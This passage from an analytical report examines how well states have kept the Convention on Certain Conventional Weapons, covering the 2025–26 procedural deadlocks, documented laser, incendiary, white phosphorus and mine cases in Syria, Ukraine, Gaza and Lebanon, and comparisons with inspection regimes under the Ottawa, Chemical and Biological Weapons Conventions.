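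The parties had planned a three-day meeting for November 2025. According to the CCW's *Final report* (2025), three regional groups of states said in September that they could not find anyone to chair it. In October the non-aligned group put forward Uganda's deputy ambassador in Geneva, on the understanding that the meeting would last one day, hold no general debate and take only the administrative decisions needed to keep the convention running in 2026. Varella (2025), who followed the meeting for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, writes in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* that it lasted 31 minutes. UNODA's document list shows that the support unit had prepared a new analysis of the compliance reports, but the shortened meeting had no time set aside for it. Governments and the ICRC could still contribute in writing, and they submitted nineteen papers.

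The day before, the mines protocol's conference had gone ahead without an agreed agenda, although the national reports had at least been on its experts' programme in September.

A long quarrel over who may speak lies behind these failures. Varella explains that some states had blocked debate at earlier meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, keeping observers out and insisting on informal sessions. Russia set out its case at the preparatory meeting of September 2026, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). The Russian delegate complained that observers had used the 2022 and 2023 meetings to make far-fetched accusations against parties, and argued that the rules give non-governmental organisations no automatic right to speak. He said Russia would accept them at this one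 meeting if they kept to their specialities and accused nobody. Otherwise, it would treat the rules of procedure as no longer confirmed.

The Russian position has some merit. The convention is an agreement between governments, and a forum that works by consensus may achieve more if its members do not spend their time answering accusations from campaigners. But the CCW has no inspectors, so much of the evidence about breaches comes from campaigners. A rule that lets them speak on technical matters but forbids them to accuse a state would remove the part of their contribution that bears on compliance.

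The compromise lasted only through the preparatory meeting. When the Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union, join the debate. This blocked the agenda and stopped the proceedings before noon, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Six hours later the president of the conference was still trying to resolve the dispute and moved the next day's talks behind closed doors. Campaigners told the newspaper that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia had given a similar explanation in September, though it considered the criticism unfounded.

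The provisional agenda included a review of the convention and its protocols, but the review never took place. Anews reported that the UN's disarmament chief especially regretted the loss because conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing.

In practice, consensus has therefore protected accused governments more than the 2006 text suggests. An accused government can block a finding, but it can also object to the agenda or to the people in the room, and then the accusation may never be raised at the meeting. In the example of the burned town, state A could count on describing the raid at the next November meeting. In November 2025 the meeting ended after half an hour, and state A would have had to put its complaint in a working paper.

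## Whether the weapons rules have been kept, and who found the breaches

Nearly all the public evidence of breaches comes from people with no role in the CCW, such as deminers, doctors, journalists, human rights researchers and UN commissions that investigate particular wars. They have found a great deal of evidence on mines, a fair amount on incendiary weapons and almost none on blinding lasers. It is often harder to settle whether an accused government broke a protocol, because some governments had never accepted it and others used munitions that its definition does not cover.

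### Blinding lasers

No government, UN body or human rights group appears to have confirmed any battlefield use of a laser designed to blind since the parties adopted Protocol IV in October 1995.

The known laser incidents do not clearly breach Protocol IV, which bans blinding laser weapons. In 2003 North Korea, which has never joined the CCW, aimed a laser at American helicopters near the border with South Korea, injuring no one. In 2018 the United States complained that Chinese personnel in Djibouti had shone military-grade lasers at its aircraft and slightly injured two pilots' eyes, which China denied. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard said that a Chinese ship had temporarily blinded some of its crew in the South China Sea. China replied that its sailors had used a hand-held speed detector and a green pointer for navigational safety. China, the Philippines and the United States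 have all accepted Protocol IV, but Djibouti and the South China Sea were not war zones, and nobody reported permanent blindness. The Philippines protested through its foreign ministry and published its own video, but it does not seem to have raised the matter under the CCW.

One of three plausible explanations for the clean record is that the ban worked. In 1995 the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser for disabling enemy optics, which could also have blinded soldiers, and a Chinese manufacturer was offering a blinding laser, the ZM-87, for export. The Pentagon cancelled the American project as the protocol negotiations ended, and China reportedly stopped making the ZM-87 some years later. Armies kept buying dazzlers, lasers that briefly overwhelm the eye without destroying it, so they still wanted to aim light at people and apparently took the distinction between dazzling and blinding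 seriously.

Another explanation is that the weapon was never much use. The operator needs a clear line of sight to someone looking the right way, and smoke, fog or suitable goggles defeat the beam. A rifle does more at the same distance. If the ban alone were holding armies back, countries outside the protocol such as North Korea, Iran or Syria might have used these lasers in earnest, and there is no good evidence that they have. But those governments may also have cared about the stigma attached to the weapon, so this comparison does not rule out some effect of the ban.

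It's also possible that nobody looked. Retinal burns don't show up on camera, and field hospitals in poor countries rarely have an eye specialist. If each use had a 30% chance of becoming public, two uses would both stay hidden about half the time, but ten would all stay hidden less than 3% of the time (0.7 to the power of 10). Isolated use could easily have escaped notice since 1995, but regular use would almost certainly have been noticed.

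The low value of the weapon probably explains most of the record, and the ban made a marginal weapon embarrassing to own.

### Incendiary weapons in Syria and Ukraine

Syria has never joined the CCW, so Protocol III did not restrict its air force. In August 2013 a jet dropped an incendiary bomb on a school in Urum al-Kubra, near Aleppo, and killed dozens of people, many of them teenagers. A BBC crew filmed the burned survivors arriving at a hospital, Human Rights Watch interviewed witnesses, and the UN commission of inquiry on Syria attributed the attack to the government.

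Russia, which entered the war in 2015, had accepted Protocol III. Human Rights Watch counted at least 18 incendiary attacks on opposition-held parts of Aleppo and Idlib between June and August 2016 and attributed them to the joint Syrian and Russian operation. That June, the Russian state broadcaster RT showed incendiary cluster bombs on a Russian aircraft at its base in Syria. If Russian pilots dropped such bombs on targets inside towns, Russia broke the protocol. But the two air forces used similar Soviet-designed bombs and sometimes the same types of aircraft, so investigators could rarely show which had carried out a given attack. In December 2015, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov had written to Human Rights Watch that incendiary weapons had caused serious humanitarian damage in Syria, but he blamed improper use and saw no need for stronger law.

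Attribution is harder still in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Incendiary Weapons* (2023) records 72 videos on social media, up to April 2023, of incendiary attacks in at least seven Ukrainian regions. By August 2024 the organisation had counted at least 157 attacks with surface-fired incendiary weapons, according to the news site SpaceWar. Human Rights Watch could not say which side launched any particular attack, because both armies have the 122-millimetre Grad rockets that carry the burning material, and videos filmed from towns seldom show who fired them.

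Both governments have accepted Protocol III, but its rule on ground-launched weapons such as these rockets is looser than its rule on air-dropped ones. To prove a breach, an investigator would need to know who fired, what the gunners were aiming at and how far away the nearest civilians were. Ukraine has accused Russia of breaking the rules on incendiary weapons. When President Zelensky accused Russia of using phosphorus bombs in March 2022, the Kremlin's spokesman answered that Russia had never violated international conventions.

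In September 2024 Ukrainian units released videos of their drones pouring burning thermite, an incendiary metal mixture, over tree lines where Russian soldiers were sheltering. Protocol III protects forests except where an enemy uses them for cover, so these attacks were probably lawful under it. Governments may publish evidence of their own attacks when they are confident the attacks are legal.

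The protocol's largest effect may have been to help prevent fire raids on the scale of those on Tokyo and Dresden in 1945. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Incendiary Weapons* (2025) credits public outrage and changes in the law for the absence of such raids in recent years. Guided bombs have also given air forces less reason to burn down whole districts.

### White phosphorus in Gaza and Lebanon

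The evidence on Israel's use of white phosphorus is much stronger than the evidence from Ukraine, but Israel has not accepted Protocol III. It is a party to the CCW itself, although SpaceWar's report wrongly says otherwise. Even if Israel had accepted the protocol, it could have invoked the exclusion of smoke rounds.

During the Gaza war of 2008–09, journalists photographed white phosphorus shells bursting over Gaza City. Human Rights Watch researchers collected fragments, and a UN fact-finding mission examined strikes on a UN compound and a hospital. Israeli officials at first denied using the shells or avoided the question, then acknowledged using them and defended this as a lawful way to lay smoke. In 2013, after campaigners petitioned Israel's High Court, the military told the court it would stop using the shells in built-up areas, with two narrow exceptions that it disclosed only to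 the judges. Exposure by outsiders and a domestic court case thus won a promise from a government that had no obligation under Protocol III.

The accusations continued after the promise. In October 2023 Human Rights Watch concluded from videos that Israeli artillery had burst white phosphorus over the port of Gaza City and over villages in southern Lebanon. The Israeli military called the claim about Gaza "unequivocally false". Two months later Washington Post journalists found fragments of white phosphorus shells in the Lebanese village of Dhayra, with production codes that identified them as American-made. In 2026 Human Rights Watch verified 23 incidents in southern Lebanon between March and May, and *Uncontrolled Burn* (Docherty, 2026) used them to argue for stronger law. Israel maintains that it fires the shells to create smokescreens and that the law does not class them as incendiary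 weapons.

Docherty, the senior arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, argues in Yeni Şafak's *HRW official says Israel's white phosphorus use violated international law* that the attacks were unlawful regardless of Protocol III. She says white phosphorus bursting in the air over a populated area cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the general laws of war already forbid it. Israel disputes this, and the CCW has no one to decide who is right. More detection would have added little here, since the argument was about the law and about what other governments were prepared to do.

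### Mines and booby-traps in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have both accepted Amended Protocol II, so each can accuse the other of breaking the same rules. Russia never joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines entirely. Ukraine did, but told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention's operation.

By June 2022 Human Rights Watch had documented at least seven types of anti-personnel mine that Russian forces had used in four Ukrainian regions, as well as booby-traps they had left as they withdrew. One type, the POM-3, jumps up and explodes when its sensor detects footsteps. Ukrainian deminers found some near Kharkiv in March 2022. Only Russia was known to possess the mine, so finding it was nearly enough to show that Russian forces had used it.

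The PFM-1 is a small plastic "butterfly" or "petal" mine that rockets and aircraft scatter. Russia and Ukraine both inherited large stocks from the Soviet Union. In January 2023 Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian rockets had scattered these mines in and around the town of Izium while Russian troops held it. Its researchers interviewed more than 100 people, and medical staff told them they had treated nearly 50 civilians with injuries apparently from the mines. Two months later the UN commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Ukrainian forces had probably carried out such attacks. Ukraine's foreign ministry promised to study the Human Rights Watch report and pointed out that the country was defending itself against an invasion.

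The researchers could work in Izium because Ukraine had retaken the town and let them in, which gave them access to evidence against Ukraine's own army. Russia has refused to cooperate with the UN commission, and independent researchers cannot work freely in the areas it occupies. The public record is therefore fuller on some Ukrainian breaches than it would be if Ukraine had been as uncooperative. Counts of proven cases also understate what happened in territory that investigators could not enter.

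Russia's complaint about the PFM-1 is based on the protocol's requirement that scattered anti-personnel mines destroy or deactivate themselves. Another version, the PFM-1S, has a self-destruct mechanism, so a complaint about a particular field depends partly on which version lay there. A deminer can usually tell by looking, but the governments have given one another totals instead of technical findings that a third country could check.

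Russia claimed in its *Situation with regard to Compliance with the Norms and Principles* (2024) that PFM-1 mines had blown up civilians in 167 cases in the Donetsk region over two years, and accused Ukraine of disguising booby-traps as phones, bags and toys. In its November 2025 paper, Russia raised the Donetsk figure to 188 by August of that year and added books, watches, icons and chainsaws to the list of disguises. It also accused Ukraine of attaching booby-traps to the bodies of civilians and soldiers, which Article 7 of the mines protocol forbids.

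Some of Russia's charges go beyond what the protocol prohibits. Russia presented it as banning any anti-personnel mine that does not self-destruct, though it permits hand-laid ones in marked and guarded areas. The 2024 paper cited American cluster submunitions as breaches of the protocol, which does not cover them. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which does. These errors do not make the reports of injured civilians false, but an independent expert would have corrected them.

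Ukraine made a nearly identical charge against Russia. Ukraine's *Obstacles to the Implementation of the CCW* (2024) describes Russian drones dropping PFM-1 mines on civilian areas of recently liberated regions from September to November 2024, with six incidents in Kherson in one month. It also lists 746 incidents with explosives that Russian forces had left behind, and more than 1,000 civilian casualties. These totals combine mines with unexploded shells and other remnants, whose presence is not in itself a breach, so they are a better measure of harm than of violations.

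Russia has answered the accusations in general terms. It says that its forces follow a military manual based on the treaties, instructors brief soldiers on the protocol's technical requirements, and commanders monitor compliance. These are the subjects the protocol's reporting form covers. Russia's response does not address the drones over Kherson. The mines in Donetsk are likewise missing from Ukraine's paper.

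The table sets out the main cases for all three weapons.

| Case | Accused government and its treaty position | Who gathered the evidence | Its reply | Use of the CCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, South China Sea, 2023 | China, party to Protocol IV | Philippine coast guard | Hand-held speed detector and pointer | None known |
| Incendiary bomb, Urum al-Kubra, 2013 | Syria, outside the CCW | BBC, Human Rights Watch, UN commission | General denials of attacking civilians | Criticism at meetings |
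| Incendiary bombs, Aleppo and Idlib, 2016 | Syria, as above, and Russia, party to Protocol III | Human Rights Watch, footage on Russian television | In 2015 Russia blamed improper use | Criticism at meetings |
| Incendiary rockets, Ukraine, since 2022 | Russia or Ukraine, both parties to Protocol III | Social media videos that Human Rights Watch tracked | Russia denies violating any convention | Working papers |
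| White phosphorus, Gaza and Lebanon, 2009 to 2026 | Israel, party to the CCW but not to Protocol III | UN mission, Human Rights Watch, journalists | Smoke shells, not incendiary weapons | Working papers, proposal for talks |
| PFM-1 mines, Izium, 2022 | Ukraine, party to Amended Protocol II | Human Rights Watch, UN commission | Promised to study the findings | Russian working papers accuse Ukraine of similar attacks elsewhere |
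| Mines and booby-traps, Ukraine, since 2022 | Russia, party to Amended Protocol II | Ukrainian deminers, Human Rights Watch | Its forces follow the rules | Working papers |

### How accusations reach the CCW

Governments make their accusations in Geneva through working papers, which any party can submit and which the UN publishes without judging them. Russia submitted *Situation with Regard to Compliance with the Norms and Principles* in 2023 and a paper with almost the same title in 2024. It submitted the 2024 paper under the agenda item on implementation and compliance, as Ukraine did with its own paper.

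Forty-five states and the European Union responded in Albania and others' *Working Paper* (2024). They said they were gravely concerned about "reports" of Russian non-compliance and reports that drones were dropping PFM-1 mines in densely populated areas. They demanded that Russia take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations, echoing the wording of Article 14 of the mines protocol and paragraph 7 of the 2006 decision.

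A year later 41 states signed Albania and others' *Working paper* (2025), which dropped the reference to reports and stated outright that Russia "continues to fail to comply with its obligations". Its backing was narrower, because the United States, Switzerland, Hungary and Liechtenstein did not sign. The United States more likely stayed out because the new administration had changed American policy on the war than because of any new evidence about mines.

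The parties had cancelled the general debate, so nobody could read the papers aloud. The published versions of the Russian, European and 41-state papers are dated 24 November 2025, twelve days after the meeting closed.

States have raised other wars in Geneva in the same way. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* lists two papers from Palestine, one from Lebanon and one from the Arab Group about violations by "the Occupying Power" in the Palestinian territory and Lebanon. Ireland was more cautious in its *Working paper* (2025), expressing deep concern about the reported use of incendiary weapons in Gaza, Lebanon, Syria and Ukraine without naming any government as responsible.

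None of the papers on Ukraine contains a request for consultations under Article 14 or the 2006 decision, or a proposal for an expert visit. Russia called for an "immediate response from the entire international community" but did not suggest that anyone check its figures. The 45 states wanted accountability but did not say which CCW procedure might provide it. They may have thought it pointless to consult an enemy, and a UN commission was already investigating the war. Confidential talks could also have taken place without leaving a trace.

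At the mines protocol's 2025 annual conference, Ukraine asked other parties for technical and financial help with demining (*Working paper*, 2025). That was a sensible use of the forum, and probably more productive than arguing with Russia there.

Russia's objections to observers have made accusations harder to raise. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reports that in November 2023 Russia wanted observers to speak only in informal sessions. In 2024 it proposed that each non-governmental body speak once, after the parties had finished their discussion, and "in a nonpoliticized manner". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4* records that Austria, Japan, Peru, the United States and several others rejected the proposal. Ukraine took the dispute as proof that Russia feared exposure.

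These blockages have most affected discussion of incendiary weapons. At the Review Conference in December 2021, Ireland proposed that the chair hold informal consultations on Protocol III. Cuba and Russia rejected this, and Russia blocked it again in 2022, according to the November edition of Human Rights Watch's *Incendiary Weapons* (2023). Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic (2022) had already advised governments to hold the discussion outside the CCW if it was blocked there.

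In Austria and others' *Working Paper on Incendiary Weapons* (2024), nine states complained that the protocol no longer had its own place on the agenda of the yearly meetings. The European Union and others' *Working paper* (2025) attributed its removal to Russian opposition. At the November 2026 Review Conference, several countries again asked for dedicated talks on incendiary weapons over the following year. Docherty told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that a small number of countries opposed the request, and the conference rejected it.

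### When states follow the laws of war

These cases show breaches but not how often states comply, because nobody reports the attacks that a military decides against. The political scientist James Morrow studied compliance statistically in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). For twentieth-century wars between states, he graded each side's conduct toward each opponent on a four-level scale from full compliance to none. He graded issues separately, including prisoners of war, the bombing of cities, chemical and biological weapons, and the treatment of civilians. He then tested which features of the two sides, the treaties and the issue were associated with better conduct.

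Reciprocity was the strongest pattern. An army was more likely to respect a rule when its opponent did, and the two sides' conduct matched more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification was also associated with better conduct by democracies, but Morrow found no comparable effect for other governments. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. In general, rules that a high command can enforce by controlling a weapon were followed more often than rules that any soldier can break on his own.

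Morrow's findings fit the CCW record fairly well. An army gets blinding lasers only if a ministry buys them, so a few officials can ensure that it complies. Small units lay mines and booby-traps, often in retreat, and their commanders may not know exactly where. The result on reciprocity suggests why both armies in Ukraine might have scattered the same mine, since an army that suffers from an illegal weapon has less reason to hold back its own. Reciprocity can prevent breaches without inspectors, because soldiers usually know what their enemy has used against them, but it can spread breaches just as easily.

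Morrow's findings are limited evidence about the CCW, because he did not grade conduct under it and he studied wars between states, which excludes most of the fighting in Syria and Gaza. Ratification may also partly reflect good intentions rather than cause good conduct, because governments that already intend to behave well are more willing to sign. His grades depend on what historians and investigators wrote down, so a breach that nobody recorded counts as compliance, as it does in the laser record.

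### How much the rules asked

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that even a perfect compliance record might reveal little about a treaty. They were answering scholars, among them Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that states keep most of their treaties most of the time and that breaches usually come from vague wording or a lack of capacity. On that view, advice and dialogue do more good than punishment.

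Downs and his colleagues did not dispute the high rate of compliance, but they objected that governments choose which treaties to write and tend to write ones they can easily keep. They measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 1% gives a government little reason to cheat, but one that abolishes them creates a strong temptation every time an industry asks for protection. The deeper the agreement, the more states gain by breaking it, and the greater the punishment needed to deter them. Good compliance with shallow treaties is therefore no evidence that deep ones would survive without enforcement.

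The earlier inequality gives the same result. If the expected penalty for a breach is 4, a government will keep a rule that means giving up a gain of 3 but break one that means giving up a gain of 10.

On this reading, the laser protocol required very little, because armies were giving up a weapon they hardly wanted. The mines protocol required more. Russia, China and Pakistan needed up to nine years to bring their stocks into line, and armies at war have a strong use for cheap mines they can scatter quickly. As this reading would lead us to expect, accusations of breaches are rare for lasers and frequent for mines. Protocol III lies in between, and some governments limited their obligations under it. Israel did not join, and the United States joined with a reservation about targets among civilians.

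There are two good replies. The first is that the depth of a treaty depends on what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Without Protocol IV, China might have sold the ZM-87 widely and other armies might have bought lasers in response, in which case the ban prevented a bad outcome while requiring little of governments. The second is that a rule can be easy to keep when governments adopt it and become demanding later if technology makes the weapon more useful, though the laser ban has not yet been tested in this way.

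The difference in recorded breaches may also reflect how easy they are to detect. Mines stay in the ground for years, where deminers find them and read the labels, while a laser leaves nothing behind. Even if armies broke both rules equally often, the public record would contain far more mine cases. Three protocols are too few to separate the effect of depth from the effect of how visible breaches are.

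## Whether a power to investigate has made a difference in other treaties

Several other treaties, unlike the CCW, let outsiders investigate a suspected breach, but their parties have rarely used this power. The main exception is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors investigated attacks in Syria for years.

### Mine missions that nobody has sent

The Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines has had a fact-finding procedure since it entered into force in March 1999. Under Article 8, a party that doubts another's compliance can send it a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the accused government has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to the next meeting of the parties, or to a special meeting if a third of them agree. The meeting can then send up to nine experts by a simple majority of those voting, so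 the accused government cannot block the mission by itself.

The experts give three days' notice. This period and the limit on the length of their stay are the same as in the American plan of 2000 for the CCW, whose drafters probably copied them. A host government may shield sensitive equipment, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. After the experts report, the parties can decide by consensus, or failing that by a two-thirds vote, to ask the government to correct the problem by a set date.

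As far as the public record shows, the parties have never sent a mission, although they have had occasions to. In 2011 Yemeni government troops laid mines at Bani Jarmooz, north of the capital. Journalists and Human Rights Watch researchers documented the casualties in 2013, and that November the government admitted a violation. It promised an investigation, but no one is known to have been convicted before civil war broke out.

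The petal mines in Izium are a better test, because Ukraine was a party to both the Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II when its rockets allegedly scattered them in 2022. Only the Ottawa Convention provided for a fact-finding mission, and no government asked for one. Ukraine's allies did not want to accuse a country under invasion, and Russia could not request a mission under Article 8 because it was not a party to the Ottawa Convention.

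The parties to the mine ban treaty did create a gentler procedure in 2014. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Decisions on the Convention's Machinery and Meetings* (2014) set up a Committee on Cooperative Compliance, made up of the president of the parties' meetings and four other governments. The committee considers informally whether a concern about a breach is "potentially credible", discusses it with the government involved, and can suggest what that government should do. It reports to the parties, who alone can make decisions, and it does not replace Article 8.

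Under its mandate, the committee can act on press reports without a formal complaint from another government. It has taken up allegations with Sudan, South Sudan, Yemen and Ukraine. The mandate has been used more than Article 8, but the committee still depends largely on what the accused government tells it.

Campaigners do much of the checking. Since 1999 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines has published the *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly survey of each country's policy, stocks, casualties and alleged use of mines. Its researchers compare official reports with other evidence and name governments, which the CCW's support unit does not do in its analyses. The researchers have no right to enter a country or a depot. A similar survey for the CCW would not require a change to the treaty, but Russia's objections to observers would make the results hard to present at CCW meetings.

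### Five countries leave the mine ban

Five countries bordering Russia have left the Ottawa Convention since 2025. Under the treaty, a withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives notice, unless the country is at war at that point.

| Country | Notice | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
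| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so they may lay anti-personnel mines again within its limits on detectability and active life.

The five governments said they were leaving because of the threat from Russia, which has kept its own mines. They did not complain about Article 8, so the withdrawals are no evidence that inspection drives members away. But the power to inspect did not keep them in either. The war in Ukraine had raised G, the gain from having mines, and a government that can leave lawfully on six months' notice has little need to cheat. The convention deserves credit for the five giving notice openly instead of building secret stocks, though they had to be open anyway to deter Russia.

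The looser treaty kept these countries under some rules after the stricter one had lost them.

### Inspecting chemical weapons and chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Its permanent staff work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Governments declare their weapons and the factories that handle certain chemicals, and OPCW inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. The inspectors monitored the destruction of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that states had declared, which ended in July 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile. In a normal year they also visit more than 200 chemical plants, most of them civilian.

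Routine inspections work well for what governments declare. For hidden weapons, Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection at any site in another party's territory. The accused government cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote against it within 12 hours.

The host government can still slow the inspectors down and restrict what they see. It has up to 108 hours after they land to give them some access within the requested area. Inside, it can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and negotiate which rooms they enter. A government could move munitions in those four and a half days, but removing every chemical trace from a building would be harder.

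No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has demanded a challenge inspection since the treaty entered into force in 1997. The accuser might have to expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities to identify the right building. If the inspectors found nothing, they could clear a government that was cheating. The accused can also demand an inspection of the accuser's military sites in return.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments have preferred asking questions to requesting challenge inspections. After laboratories found that a Novichok nerve agent had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, 45 countries formally put questions to Russia under Article IX in October 2021. The convention requires an answer within ten days, while the CCW's consultation clause sets no deadline. Russia replied in time with questions of its own, and the 45 countries did not request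 an inspection.

### What investigators found in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus. Al Jazeera (2026) reports that the attack killed more than 1,400 civilians by some counts, and that Syria joined under American and Russian pressure to avoid threatened air strikes. UN investigators confirmed that the rockets contained sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who fired the rockets. Syria had agreed to give up its weapons before the investigators published their report, so the threat of force had more effect than their finding.

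Inspectors then monitored the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared. Syria had also declared 26 sites, but the OPCW later suspected around 100 more, according to AP (2026). The inspectors repeatedly found inconsistencies, and for more than a decade the OPCW refused to accept Syria's declaration as complete. Other governments therefore knew that the declaration was unreliable, even though inspectors could not find the missing weapons.

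As chemical attacks in Syria continued, the OPCW's director-general created a fact-finding mission in 2014 to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not by whom. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and blamed the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard gas. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in November 2017.

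In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks. The team the OPCW set up to do this could not enter Syria, so it worked from samples, munition fragments, interviews, satellite images and flight data. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah in March 2017 and chlorine on Saraqib in February 2018. Syria and Russia rejected the findings, but their denials did not persuade most other governments.

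In April 2021 the parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. It was the first such penalty for any member, and i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls it "largely symbolic". The vote came more than four years after the attacks on Ltamenah.

Other governments had punished Syria much more severely without waiting for the inspectors. American missiles hit a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian facilities a week after a chlorine attack on Douma, before OPCW investigators had reached the site. Reported chemical attacks became rare after that. The air strikes may have helped, but the government was also winning the war and had less use for gas. The later OPCW findings came after the decline had begun,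 so they could hardly have caused it.

Assad fell in December 2024, and his successors opened undeclared sites to the inspectors, who announced in May 2026 that they had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. These weapons had stayed hidden through eleven years of inspections, until the new government cooperated. On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, by consensus according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency.

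The investigations nevertheless produced detailed findings from an institution to which Syria and Russia both belonged, which national intelligence agencies could not have done. Those findings led 87 governments to vote for a penalty. The investigators also preserved evidence that prosecutors can use.

Russia has faced similar diplomatic consequences over Ukraine, which accuses it of using banned chemicals at the front. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth year in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council. Interfax-Ukraine (2026), quoting Ukraine's foreign minister, gives 117 votes for Poland, 111 for Estonia and 46 for Russia. Russia would probably have lost many votes anyway because of hostility to the invasion.

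### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then broke it by expanding its weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow the following year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the consultations went no further. American scientists who visited the city in the early 1990s found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound on a single day. A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had described the Soviet biological weapons programme to British intelligence in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin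 acknowledged it in 1992.

The Soviet case is the strongest evidence that an unverified ban can fail completely, but it does not prove that inspectors would have caught the programme. A vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures in hours. When American and British teams visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, their hosts concealed much from them, but the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived.

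UN inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, including the right to go anywhere without warning. It still took them until 1995 to force Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons. Their best evidence was that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq might never have admitted it without inspectors who could demand records and explanations year after year.

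The Biological Weapons Convention lets a party complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in October 2022, after a consultative meeting failed to settle its accusation that the United States and Ukraine were doing military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia proposed, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained. Opponents of fact-finding in the CCW had worried about accusations of this kind. The publicity helped Russia a little, but the vote showed that governments can refuse to act on a weak complaint.

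Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have been discussing verification again since 2022, when they created a working group on the subject. Its founding president told delegates that the group had ended a 21-year deadlock, according to a UN transcript. The group missed its preferred finishing date of 2025. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that 93.5% of the group's draft report had formal or informal agreement by the end of August 2026, including nearly all the points on what verification talks might cover. The United States had questioned references to legally binding measures, and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the text in recent sessions.

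The figure makes the parties seem closer to inspections than they are. The main recommendation on verification in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) is to set up another working group. It would discuss on-site inspection, compulsory declarations and ways of investigating allegations, and report to a Review Conference that Guthrie expects in 2032. The parties have also agreed on individual paragraphs only provisionally, so any party can reopen the text if the whole report fails. Five days of negotiation remain, from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Delegations also still have to settle a long dispute over controls on the transfer of materials and technology, an issue that NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as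 deeply contested.

Guthrie argues that the Biological Weapons Convention has been an underlying success despite its weakness, because biological weapons have not become widespread. That is true, and the ban has probably helped by making the weapons disreputable, but they are also hard to control on a battlefield, so most armies had little to gain from them. The Soviet programme shows that one determined government can hide a very large breach while most others comply.

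The main standing procedure for investigating an alleged biological attack is the UN Secretary-General's mechanism. Any UN member can report a suspected attack, and the Secretary-General can send investigators without a Security Council vote, although they still need access to the site. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and fifteen other countries called for a review of the mechanism's rules, which date from 1989, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The rules may well need updating, but Russia has tried to stop other investigations of its ally Syria, so its critics have reason to fear that a review would weaken the mechanism.

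### A commission used once

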